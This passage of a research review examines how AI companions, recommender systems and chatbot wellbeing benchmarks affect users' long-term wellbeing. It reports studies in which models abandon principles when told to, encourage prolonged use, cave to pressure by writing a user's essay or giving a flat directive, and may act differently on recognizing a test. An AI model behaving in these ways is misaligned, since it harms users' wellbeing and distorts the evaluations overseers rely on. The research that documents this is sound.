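However, Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only in 2025, so some participants may already have had a problem when they described their motives in 2024. The two measures also overlap. One covers using AI to manage feelings, and the other is adapted from a scale that counts using AI to relieve anxiety as a sign of a problem. People who score high on one will tend to score high on the other even if neither causes the other.

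Serious problems were rare in this group, with only seven of the 114 scoring above the midpoint of the scale. But 74% of those who didn't return had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who did, so the study may have lost the people most at risk. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that likewise found too little evidence to call people's bonds with AI a behavioural addiction.

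### Who seems to benefit

Averages can hide the fact that some users benefit while others are harmed. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined social media data with user interviews. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, calls the effects "highly context dependent" in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

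Older people may benefit from AI companions. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, particularly if they had few human ties. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, studied Character.AI users and found no sign that companionship with a chatbot made up for having few friends. Differences in age, culture or the apps might explain this. Or some of the older users may have been less lonely because of visits from a grandchild who set up the chatbot. Among the older people who used AI for company, those more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier.

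*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports a cross-lagged analysis of three surveys. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly less lonely at the next survey but also more anxious about social interaction, and this anxiety predicted greater loneliness later. If chatbot support causes this anxiety, it could shrink a student's comfort zone while making them feel less alone. The paper treats these links as predictions, not proof of cause, and anxious students may simply seek more support from AI.

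People who use a chatbot to prepare for real conversations may have the most to gain. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Dunn and colleagues in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the others talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to later have the conversation.

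Dunn thinks people benefited mainly from working out how to start. That is encouraging for someone like Ruth, though a month of help with her opening sentence was not enough.

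## Recommender systems judged over months instead of clicks

Companies have run recommender systems for much longer than chatbots, so they have had more time to find out how poorly clicks measure how much users benefit. A click shows that something attracted a person at that moment, but not whether they were glad of it an hour later or whether a year of such clicks did them any good.

### When more viewing brings less benefit

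If the guests at a party empty a bowl of crisps, the host may conclude that they love crisps and refill it, while some of them are hoping that the bowl will disappear. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to explain how a platform that sincerely wants to please its users can make them worse off. Their model gives each person two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead, and the model counts only its benefit. Four numbers describe a session:

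- **v** is the average value of an item while the person still wants more.
- **W** is the value of whatever else they could do in the time one item takes.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that they still want more.
- **p** is the chance that an item is so tempting that they go on to the next without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average, a person who opens the app gets:

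items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the overrun, when they lose time and gain nothing.

Suppose Ruth watches short videos in the evening, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. She wants ten videos on average and gains one point from each. The platform then makes its videos more moreish but no better.

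| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.9, Ruth watches almost twice as much and loses nine-tenths of the benefit. At 0.92, opening the app would leave her worse off, so she stops using it. A company that tracked only her viewing would see it rise steadily and then suddenly stop.

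Longer sessions can also mean that Ruth benefits more. If p stays at 0 and the videos hold her interest for longer, so that q rises to 0.95, she watches 20 videos and gains 20 points. The company would find it very hard to distinguish this case from the one in which she watches 19 videos and gains a single point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing benefit when no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. A library of lectures might meet those conditions, but a feed that mixes lectures with celebrity gossip probably would not.

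The model shows that engagement and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the forward-looking self is right about what is good for the person. But someone who planned to watch one lecture and instead spent the evening laughing at sketches with a flatmate may have made the better choice.

### Recommending what people will actually choose

Even when a platform knows which items do people good, recommending them often fails, as Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them once ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix by post, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

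Their model gives each item an enrichment value, which is the lasting or considered value the person gets from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. People choose the option with the highest score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower λ means a more impulsive choice. The options include whatever the person could do away from the platform. Here is an invented example with λ = 0.4:

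| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Drama | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Comic clips | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Revising for an exam | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |

On an evening when a student would otherwise scroll in another app, the recommender's best choice is to offer only the drama, which provides an enrichment of 6. If it offers only the documentary, the student scrolls instead and gets 1. If it offers all three programmes, the student chooses the clips and gets 2.

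The night before the exam, the student's alternative to watching the drama is revising. If the platform offers the drama, the student watches it and gets an enrichment of 6. If it offers nothing, the student revises and gets 10. More consumption means less enrichment here, so a recommender that served the student would recommend nothing. That is a lot to ask of a business that competes for users' time. Anwar and colleagues note that Netflix's Reed Hastings has counted even sleep among the company's competitors.

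To estimate enrichment, Anwar and colleagues assume that people give it more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. A film that people often pick but rate poorly is therefore probably tempting and not very enriching. Their recommender outperformed the alternatives in simulations and on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. But MovieLens only records what viewers thought of the films and has no data on how their lives went. The method also requires knowing something about what people would otherwise be doing, which a platform mostly can't see.

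### Why keeping users is not the same as helping them

Ruth's sudden departure suggests an obvious remedy, which is to reward a recommender for keeping people over the long run. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, built such a system, partly at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Their software, FeedRec, chooses each item to maximize the total reward it expects from then on, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The reward is a weighted sum of measures such as clicks, how far the person scrolls, and how soon they return:

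return reward = β / time until the next visit

With β set to one day, the system receives a reward of 1 when a customer returns after a day, 0.14 after a week, and 24 after an hour. Zou and colleagues reason that satisfied people come back sooner, but the formula gives the system the highest rewards for people who use the app compulsively.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people stop coming when the app leaves them worse off, so retention shows only that the benefit is above zero. Ruth keeps returning at p = 0.9, where she gets a tenth of the benefit she could get. A company that maximized both viewing and retention would settle just short of the point where she stops returning.

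Advice to take a break looks like a case where a platform puts users first. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, show that it can also be good business. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Use of the platform is the predator and the user's interest is the prey, so heavy use eats up the interest that sustains it. If the platform answers a share b of requests with a suggested break, the long-run rate of use is:

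rate = (γ/δ) × 1/(1 − b) × [1 − (α/β)/(1 − b)]

Here β is the pull of the recommendations, α is how fast the habit fades without them, γ is how fast interest recovers, and δ is how fast use exhausts it. The rate is highest when b = 1 − 2α/β, or when b = 0 if that number is negative.

Suppose the recommendations pull one user four times as strongly as the habit fades (β = 4α). The best share of breaks is then a half, which raises long-run use by a third. If they pull another user only one and a half times as strongly as the habit fades (β = 1.5α), any break lowers his use, so the system would never suggest one, even if he was scrolling until three in the morning and wished he could stop.

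Saig and Rosenfeld tested the method on simulated users based on MovieLens ratings. It raised long-term engagement by about 6%. A simple rule that suggested a break after a fixed amount of use raised it by 5.7%, though they had picked the best threshold for that rule in hindsight. They measured only engagement, and assumed that long-term engagement is closely connected to wellbeing.

The two goals agree when overuse would wear a person out and drive them away, but they conflict when the person would be better off permanently using the platform less. With p = 0.8, a break just as Ruth had seen enough would cut her viewing from 14 videos to 10 and raise her benefit from 6 to 10. Kleinberg and colleagues would count that as a success and as a sign that the videos were too moreish. Saig and Rosenfeld's system would keep the break only if Ruth made up for the lost viewing later.

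### Asking users directly

The platforms that Cunningham and colleagues brought together had already begun asking people whether items were worth their time. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using such answers to learn what kind of content a platform has, since there are too few answers to guide every recommendation. If the benefit people report rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming.

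A company can also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. At p = 0.8, Ruth wanted to watch 10 videos and watched 14. The difference of 4 depends only on moreishness. This comparison is useful as a diagnosis but not as a target, because a platform could eliminate all regret by driving everyone away.

Smitha Milli and colleagues used surveys to test Twitter's ranking. As Anwar and colleagues summarize it, people were more satisfied with political tweets selected using their stated preferences than with those the engagement-based system picked, and felt fewer negative emotions. This is good evidence that engagement and satisfaction can differ on a real platform. But people were judging tweets they had just read, so the surveys measured satisfaction with a session, not how their lives were going months later.

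Evidence of an effect on wellbeing itself is rarer. In their 2021 account of company practice, Stray and colleagues mention a health app from the telecoms company Telefónica. Researchers there found that matching activities to users' personalities, such as suggesting social activities to extroverts, could meaningfully improve their wellbeing. Recommending activities is a more direct way to affect wellbeing than recommending videos.

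### Changing what people see for months

Outside researchers long depended on platforms to run experiments on ranking. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, January 2024) offered $60,000 in prizes for better algorithms and promised to test the winners on Facebook, X and Reddit without the companies' help. A browser extension would intercept each person's feed and reorder, add or remove posts before the feed appeared.

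In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives from September 2024 to February 2025. Two of the alternatives ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum. The last two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes of each party.

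Across all five, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own side and the other side narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so at least on X, the company's own ranking did not maximize the time these people spent there.

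Wellbeing did not change significantly. Participants reported on the past two weeks using the WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire about feeling cheerful, calm, active and rested and having an interesting daily life. The estimates for the five feeds ranged from −0.016 to 0.013 standard deviations, and their margins of error rule out average effects larger than about 0.07 in either direction. This is one of the more informative null results on wellbeing, but the study tested a limited change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The last survey came roughly three to four months after the feeds changed, and only 3,739 people answered it.

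Participants also answered questions about their experiences on the platforms, including whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that affected them badly. Their answers became slightly worse overall, by 0.038 standard deviations. The added news (−0.068) and the posts that challenged stereotypes (−0.064) accounted for most of the decline, so a company that judged feeds by these answers would have rejected both.

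For the news feed, that might have been a mistake, because it also reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, the most of any feed. The stereotype-challenging feed had no significant effect on hostility, so its users had a slightly worse experience for no clear gain. So discomfort doesn't show that a feed is doing people good. The feed that moved compassionate posts up and outrage down reduced hostility almost as much as the news feed did (0.042), without a significant decline in people's experience.

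### When a cleaner feed makes people feel worse

In a smaller experiment, several members of the same team followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*). For some users, a browser extension hid every post and comment that a classifier predicted at least a third of readers would find toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The others either saw everything or had a similar number of posts hidden at random.

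After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse among people with the filter, and the share with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Hiding random posts had no such effect, so a shorter feed alone does not explain the harm. Symptoms were still higher twelve weeks after the start.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter removed some of people's social life along with the rudeness. You can learn what a cousin cares about even from a furious post. In support of this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users rather than celebrities and organizations. It was also large among people who mainly used Facebook (0.17) or X (0.21) and close to zero among those who mainly used Reddit (0.01), where people gather more around topics than friends.

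A larger trial should repeat this before any platform acts on it. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the feed that moved toxic posts down had almost no effect (0.003) on the wellbeing of the roughly 1,400 people assigned to it. Both results could be right, because moving a post down is milder than hiding it and the WHO-5 measures good moods instead of symptoms. The smaller trial is also more likely to have overestimated the effect.

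People with the filter were no more likely than the others to report that their social media experience had changed. If the harm is real, it appeared only in people's answers about themselves, so a survey about the feed would not have detected it.

Deactivation experiments measure the effect of a whole platform, as the ChatGPT trial did for AI assistants. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite two such experiments by Hunt Allcott and colleagues. Giving up Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections raised people's wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, and giving it up before the 2020 election improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 standard deviations. A study of Facebook's spread across American colleges from 2004 to 2006 found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when the site arrived.

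These small effects suggest a limit to what better ranking can achieve. If removing Facebook altogether raises wellbeing by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, rearranging its posts will probably do less, unless a good feed could make people better off than having no feed. The average effect combines people who lost touch with friends and people who gained free time in the evenings, and it depends on the value of what people do instead, which Kleinberg and colleagues call W.

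### Recommenders meant to help people grow

None of these experiments measured growth. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (Jannach, Said and colleagues, 2024) gives part of the reason. Most research on recommenders proposes a new algorithm and checks how well it predicts old data about films or shopping, without involving users. Better predictions don't necessarily make a better service. Netflix, for example, never used the winning entry in its million-dollar prediction contest.

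Growth is easiest to define in education. A system that recommended only courses in which a student was likely to get good marks would steer them towards easy ones. Jannach and colleagues argue that harder courses may do more for the student's development, and that researchers usually have to follow students over time to know whether a recommender helped. Health researchers have used a similar principle to build systems that suggest changes to diet or daily habits based partly on a person's ability.

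Knijnenburg and colleagues proposed extra lists to support self-actualization, including one of items the system predicts the user will hate. A viewer who tries one of these items may find that the prediction was wrong, or get a clearer idea of what she dislikes and why. Either way, she learns something that safe choices could not have taught her. But a viewer who just wants a film for Friday night would probably rate the list badly.

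Yu Liang and Martijn Willemsen tested whether the effect of a nudge towards unfamiliar music lasts. In their 2022 study, people used a tool to explore a music genre of their choice in four sessions over six weeks. The tool built a playlist from the genre, and users could move it closer to their existing taste or further away. The researchers varied how close the playlist was to each user's taste at the start. People who began with a less familiar playlist also chose less familiar music in the second session, but the effect faded in later sessions as they followed their own preferences.

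The exploration itself had more effect on people's listening than the nudge did. Over the six weeks, the tracks they played most on Spotify moved somewhat closer to the genre they had been exploring. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because it measures what they listened to outside the tool. However, people who volunteer to explore a genre may already be starting to like it, and six weeks is too short to know whether they will still play it a year later.

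Broader taste is a kind of growth, but it mostly doesn't count as comfort-zone expansion, because trying an unfamiliar song doesn't involve entering or managing a difficult situation. The song may be mildly unpleasant, but the listener can skip it, and nothing bad happens if she doesn't enjoy it. But if a woman who avoids going out alone discovers jazz through a playlist and starts going to a club by herself every month, her comfort zone has expanded. A researcher would have to record her club visits to detect this, because the playlist data would look the same if she had stayed at home.

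### What has changed since 2022

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a review by a group that included staff from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, lists optimizing for long-term outcomes among the important open problems. Others are working out what effects recommenders cause and finding feedback other than users' behaviour.

Researchers have since made the most progress on finding out what effects recommenders have. Independent teams can now change the feeds of thousands of people on several platforms at once and ask them months later how they are doing. These experiments are still expensive. Recruitment for the ranking experiment cost more than $400,000, and its organizers had to contact over 250,000 people to find participants.

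Optimizing for those outcomes remains much harder, in large part because data is scarce. During the ranking experiment, the extension recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions. The final survey, which asked about wellbeing, received 3,739 responses, or about one for every 22,000 actions. Statistical proxies for slow outcomes are one attempt to learn more from so few responses.

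## Benchmarks and simulated users

Benchmarks avoid the shortage of survey answers because they don't involve users. A benchmark is a fixed set of test situations with a procedure for scoring a model's responses. A developer can run one before anyone uses the model and again after each update.

A benchmark score describes a model's behaviour, and developers have to infer any effect on users. That inference is sound only if the score describes the behaviour correctly, so that a model marked down for flattery did flatter someone, and if the behaviour affects people in the way the benchmark's designers assume. Designers have mostly checked the first condition, because checking the second requires following real people.

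### From scenario to score

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with a learner choosing between a design course and a programming course. The test starts from a metric, which is one behaviour to look for in a conversation. Here, the behaviour is inviting the learner to weigh the options using their own interests and priorities.

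A language model writes a scenario in which a learner asks the tested model to choose for them. A second language model plays the learner for up to six turns. Its instructions are to press for a direct recommendation and, at the third turn, to stress that enrolment closes soon. Otherwise it responds to what the tested model writes. Software adds typing errors to the simulated learner's messages to make them look more human.

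Suppose the tested model compares the two courses' fees and job prospects, then recommends programming once the learner mentions the deadline. A third language model, the judge, receives the conversation and a rubric that defines the behaviour and gives rules for unclear cases. The judge answers yes or no and gives a short reason. The answer here should be no, because the tested model compared the courses itself and never invited the learner to think.

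ImpactBench has 809 metrics. For 460 of them the behaviour is desirable and a yes is a pass, while for the other 349 it is undesirable and a no is a pass. Each metric has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, and ten models went through all of them:

809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations

### Five benchmarks and their results

Four other benchmarks differ from ImpactBench mainly in the source of their test material. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) describes HumaneBench, made by the company Building Humane Technology. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark. The benchmarks in *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) and *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi et al., 2026) started from the words of real people.

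| Benchmark | Test material | What it scores | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumaneBench | 800 written scenarios | Eight principles, including respect for attention and long-term wellbeing | AI, with some human checks |
| Flourishing AI Benchmark | 1,229 questions, one reply each | Seven dimensions of a good life | An answer key, and AI models playing experts |
| ImpactBench | Conversations with a simulated user | 809 behaviours | AI, with some human checks |
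| EUDAIMONIA | 969 opening messages, a third of them real and the rest rewritten from real ones | Nine behaviours to avoid | AI, with some human checks |
| Cognitive Atrophy Bench | 1,576 real counselling conversations | Whether replies take over the user's thinking and coping | Trained clinical reviewers |

The published HumaneBench and Flourishing AI scores date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested. GPT-5 did best on HumaneBench, and Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 did worst, according to *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*. The highest Flourishing AI score among 28 models was 72 out of 100.

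Hilliard and colleagues combine their seven dimensions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the seventh root. A model that scores 90 on six dimensions and 10 on the seventh would have an ordinary average of 79 but a geometric mean of 66, so good scores elsewhere only partly make up for a very bad one. One dimension is faith and spirituality, so a model that handles religion badly gets a much lower total, even if the person choosing a chatbot has no interest in religion.

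ImpactBench, which includes metrics adapted from both benchmarks, is the best guide to newer models. In results published in October 2026, the ten models tested showed the desirable behaviours adapted from the Flourishing AI Benchmark in 80.1% of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.9%. For HumaneBench, the figures were 64.4% and 34.0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash avoided HumaneBench's undesirable behaviours in 10% of conversations, and Grok 4.6, the best of the ten, avoided them in 52%. These figures can't be compared with the 2025 scores because the scoring is different and the simulated users were trying to make the models fail.

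Across all 809 metrics, the models showed desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided undesirable ones 53.1% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest rates (75.1% and 68.4%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash the lowest (59.2% and 29.8%). The models differed much more in avoiding undesirable behaviours than in showing desirable ones, so a developer who tested only for helpfulness would miss most of the difference between them.

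EUDAIMONIA covers more recent models. Huang and colleagues searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for opening messages that had led the chatbot to, for example, flatter the user, claim to have hobbies or a body, or offer itself as a replacement for human company. They used 322 such messages unchanged and had language models rewrite similar ones to make another 647. Seven annotators asked to pick the real message from a pair were right only 29% of the time, so the rewrites apparently looked more natural than the originals.

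Of the four models released in September 2026, Grok 4.7 broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 34%. Grok 3, released 19 months before Grok 4.7, broke them in 67.3%, so developers can change this behaviour quickly. Longer reasoning does not seem to help, since Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules in about 31% of checks with or without it. Huang and colleagues chose messages on which earlier models had failed, so ordinary conversations would produce far fewer violations.

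Badawi and colleagues give each reply a risk score from 0 to 1, which rises when the model prescribes solutions, assumes it knows what the user means, or offers inaccurate empathy. The five models they tested averaged between 0.52 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 0.61 (GPT-5.3) on single messages. They note that they measured only replies, not changes in users, although the term "cognitive atrophy" suggests such a change.

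### What a long-term wellbeing score means

"Prioritizing long-term wellbeing" is one of HumaneBench's eight principles, and it sounds like the very outcome that developers want to measure. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, a teenager asks whether to skip meals to lose weight. A model presumably does well by advising against it, explaining the risks and suggesting that the teenager talk to a doctor or parent. Four of the metrics that ImpactBench adapted from HumaneBench give a further idea of what judges look for:

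- suggesting breaks from the conversation
- encouraging social contact in the real world
- correcting a user's false sense of intimacy with the AI
- helping a user learn in stages

A high score therefore means that the model wrote what a judge considers good advice about the long term. The test ends when the model replies, and there was no real teenager whose wellbeing could have changed. A real teenager might agree with the same reply and skip lunch anyway. Even following sensible advice may not be enough. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most people followed an AI's advice but were no better off weeks later than people who had chatted about hobbies.

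Ruth's chatbot could do well on this principle every evening for a month just by telling her that rest matters, that her friends would want to hear about this, and that she might take a break from the app. It could do well even if she agreed each time and kept working Saturdays.

Low scores may be more informative. Nearly all the models that HumaneBench tested "enthusiastically encouraged" more interaction when users had been chatting for hours or using AI to avoid real-world tasks. This doesn't prove harm either, but such encouragement seems unlikely to help someone in Ruth's position.

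### Items that come closest to growth

ImpactBench includes items on whether models suggest small steps that users can try by themselves, ask guiding questions, and encourage healthy coping. Of its 14 subject areas, models did worst in learning and skill development. They showed the desirable behaviours in 45.9% of those conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in only 16.3%, mostly because they did the user's work for them.

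Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also report that models suggested small steps to teenagers 26.7 percentage points less often than to adults. This finding is weaker than it looks because each metric was based on only 30 conversations per age group, three for each of ten models, so the gap amounts to eight conversations. With hundreds of metrics to choose from, some gaps that large will appear by chance.

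ImpactBench's test of whether a model coaches people to set protective boundaries and confide in people they trust is probably the closest to measuring comfort-zone expansion. Models passed it in 93.3% of conversations. The Flourishing AI Benchmark's definition of character includes giving up some happiness now for more later, a related but much broader idea. None of EUDAIMONIA's nine rules or Cognitive Atrophy Bench's ten measures of reply behaviour rewards a model for encouraging someone to face what they dread.

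Some rules could count against a good coach. Badawi and colleagues treat direct advice as a sign that the model is taking over, because they hold that counselling should support a client's own reasoning. A coach could therefore be marked down for telling Ruth to name a date for the talk with her manager. EUDAIMONIA forbids encouraging return visits beyond what the user asked for, so "tell me on Thursday how it went" might count as a violation, even though having to report back could be what gets her to act. To tell whether check-ins are helping Ruth or just keeping her coming back, a judge would need to know whether she needs fewer of them as the weeks pass.

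Other rules forbid behaviour whose effect on wellbeing is uncertain. EUDAIMONIA's rules, for example, forbid a model from presenting itself as having emotions. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more attached to chatbots that did this, but their emotional health was the same as with distant chatbots. There are other reasons to forbid it, such as honesty and possible harm that takes longer than a month to appear, but a fall in violations is not evidence that users are doing better.

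### Scoring the whole conversation

A model may give a good first reply and fail only when the user pushes back. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user was deciding whether to move away for a job with better prospects. GPT-5.6 Terra suggested a way to compare the options. The user became frustrated and demanded an answer, and the model replied, "Turn down this offer." When the user questioned this change, the model said it had been too certain and returned to the trade-offs. A judge who saw only the first or last reply would have found nothing wrong.

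In another conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for help with a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas but, under pressure, wrote the whole essay. It later refused to invent citations, and someone who read only that refusal would think the model was strict.

Badawi and colleagues score the trajectory of a conversation as well as its average. For 72 conversations of ten turns each, they recorded the first score, the highest, the average, the change from first to last, and how much the scores varied. An invented example with five turns shows what this adds:

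| Chatbot | Risk score at each turn | Average | Highest | Change from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.7 | +0.6 |

The averages are identical, but chatbot A gave one overbearing reply and recovered, while chatbot B gradually took over. A's single bad reply might matter more if the user were in crisis. For someone who talks to a chatbot every evening, B is more worrying if the trend continues into the next conversation. In the real ratings, all five models moved from open questions towards closed ones as conversations went on.

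Trajectories are better than endpoints for measuring growth because good help should change over time. A teacher who gives a beginner a lot of support and withdraws it over a term would look inconsistent if someone scored each lesson against the same standard. A benchmark could instead check whether the model reduces its help as the user does more of the work. None of these five covers enough time to do that.

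The people in Badawi and colleagues' transcripts were talking to human counsellors, so they could not react to the models. Huang and colleagues' test of longer conversations has a similar limitation. Each model takes over a real ChatGPT conversation and writes the next reply, but the user's later messages stay the same whatever it writes. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest violation rates, at 20.1% and 24.0% of checks. The conversations come from the public WildChat dataset, but Huang and colleagues have not released their selection of 229 conversations or its labels, so the low rates are unlikely to come from training on the test itself.

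The main reason to use a simulated user is that it reacts to the AI's replies. Ten experts within the ImpactBench project rated 86 of its conversations and found the simulated user somewhat or very realistic in 81.4% of them. These ratings show that the messages are plausible, but real people might still have written something else or closed the app.

### Disagreement among judges

When ImpactBench's judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, assessed the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. Outside experts reviewed a sample, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. Random guessing between the two possible verdicts would match about half the time, so the judge was roughly two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

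The experts disagreed most about learning. Five of them graded models pass, borderline or fail on helping a user learn in stages. Any two experts gave the same grade only 44% of the time, compared with 73% when they judged whether a model had corrected a false sense of intimacy. They disagreed partly because step-by-step instructions can look like support for a learner's reasoning when they aren't. An AI judge can apply one interpretation consistently, but that interpretation may still be wrong.

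Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* warns against letting a model grade itself or related models. ImpactBench's judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. It came second on both kinds of behaviour, just behind GPT-5.6 Terra from the same family. The two may have behaved best, but the comparison would be more convincing with a judge from another company.

Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as their main judge, and the ranking of models barely changed when they used GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. The Claude judge also ranked models from two rival companies above every Claude model, so there was little sign of bias towards Claude models.

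Sometimes a benchmark's scores are a reason to suspect its rubric. One set of ImpactBench metrics covers whether a model imposes its own judgement on a user's plans. Ten models failed all 420 conversations on the set's seven undesirable behaviours. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend checking the rubric and the verdicts before blaming the models.

### Instructions and models that recognize a test

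HumaneBench ran its scenarios three times: without special instructions, with instructions to follow the eight principles, and with instructions to disregard them. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that ten of the 15 models turned harmful when told to disregard the principles. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well.

A score therefore applies to a model under particular instructions. A companion app could use a model with excellent scores and add a hidden instruction to keep people talking. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested models through the programming interface, without the memory, safeguards and standing instructions of a finished product. Anthropic recommends testing the consumer chatbot itself to support claims about it. Memory could matter a great deal for Ruth, because a chatbot with no record of the first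 eight drafts would have no reason to object to another one.

Models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which could bias a score in either direction. A model might behave better than it would with real users, or misbehave because it infers that the researchers are looking for misbehaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to make their simulated users less obvious and checked transcripts for leaked instructions, but could not rule out either effect. Their experts judged that 70.9% of the sampled conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model, which may itself reveal the test. Messages from real people, like those in EUDAIMONIA, should make a test harder to recognize.

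### What would validate a simulated month

A developer could have a language model play Ruth in 30 conversations covering a month and get the result the same day. But the model would also have to make up what happens between conversations, including whether she speaks to her manager on day nine and what he says, based on its predictions of how people behave. If the simulated Ruth did well with a coaching chatbot, this would show only that the language model predicts that coaching works.

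To check such expectations, researchers would have to simulate a trial already run with real people and compare the results. The trial by Kirk and colleagues would be a demanding test because participants' early preference for the warm chatbots shrank over the month, while emotional health hardly differed between the warm and distant versions. A simulation that predicted a large drop in emotional health would fail the test, even if its transcripts looked natural.

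The trial's results must not be in the language model's training data, or the model might repeat them. Researchers could avoid this by publishing the simulation's predictions before the trial ends. They would also need several trials, because one correct prediction could be luck. A simulation that picked at random which of two chatbots would leave people better off would have only about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten comparisons right.

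Archiwaranguprok and colleagues leave the link between their scores and users' outcomes to future research. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* calls that research "an essential next step".

Researchers could check a benchmark more cheaply, without simulating a month, by running it on chatbots that human trials have already compared, such as the ordinary chatbot and the hint-giving tutor from the Turkish high school. Since only the ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores, a benchmark item about helping people learn should clearly favour the tutor. If it didn't, researchers would have little reason to trust the benchmark on effects that take months to appear.

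## Using long-term benefit as a training objective, and who decides what counts

Training a chatbot to leave people better off is harder than choosing between two finished chatbots whose long-term effects are known. Training works on individual replies, but the benefit appears months later, after hundreds of replies and everything else in the person's life. Training also reinforces whatever raises the score, even if the developer wouldn't consider it a benefit.

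### Finding the replies that helped

Suppose Ruth gets 600 replies over three months and then reports that she no longer works Saturdays. If the developer rewards all 600 equally, most of the rewards will probably go to replies that made no difference, and some may go to replies that held her back. Data from many users would help, because useful replies should turn up more often among people who do well. But if asking someone to name a date improves coping by 0.05 standard deviations, the developer needs about 6,400 users who were asked and 6,400 who were not to detect the effect of that one choice, and a chatbot makes choices like this at every turn.

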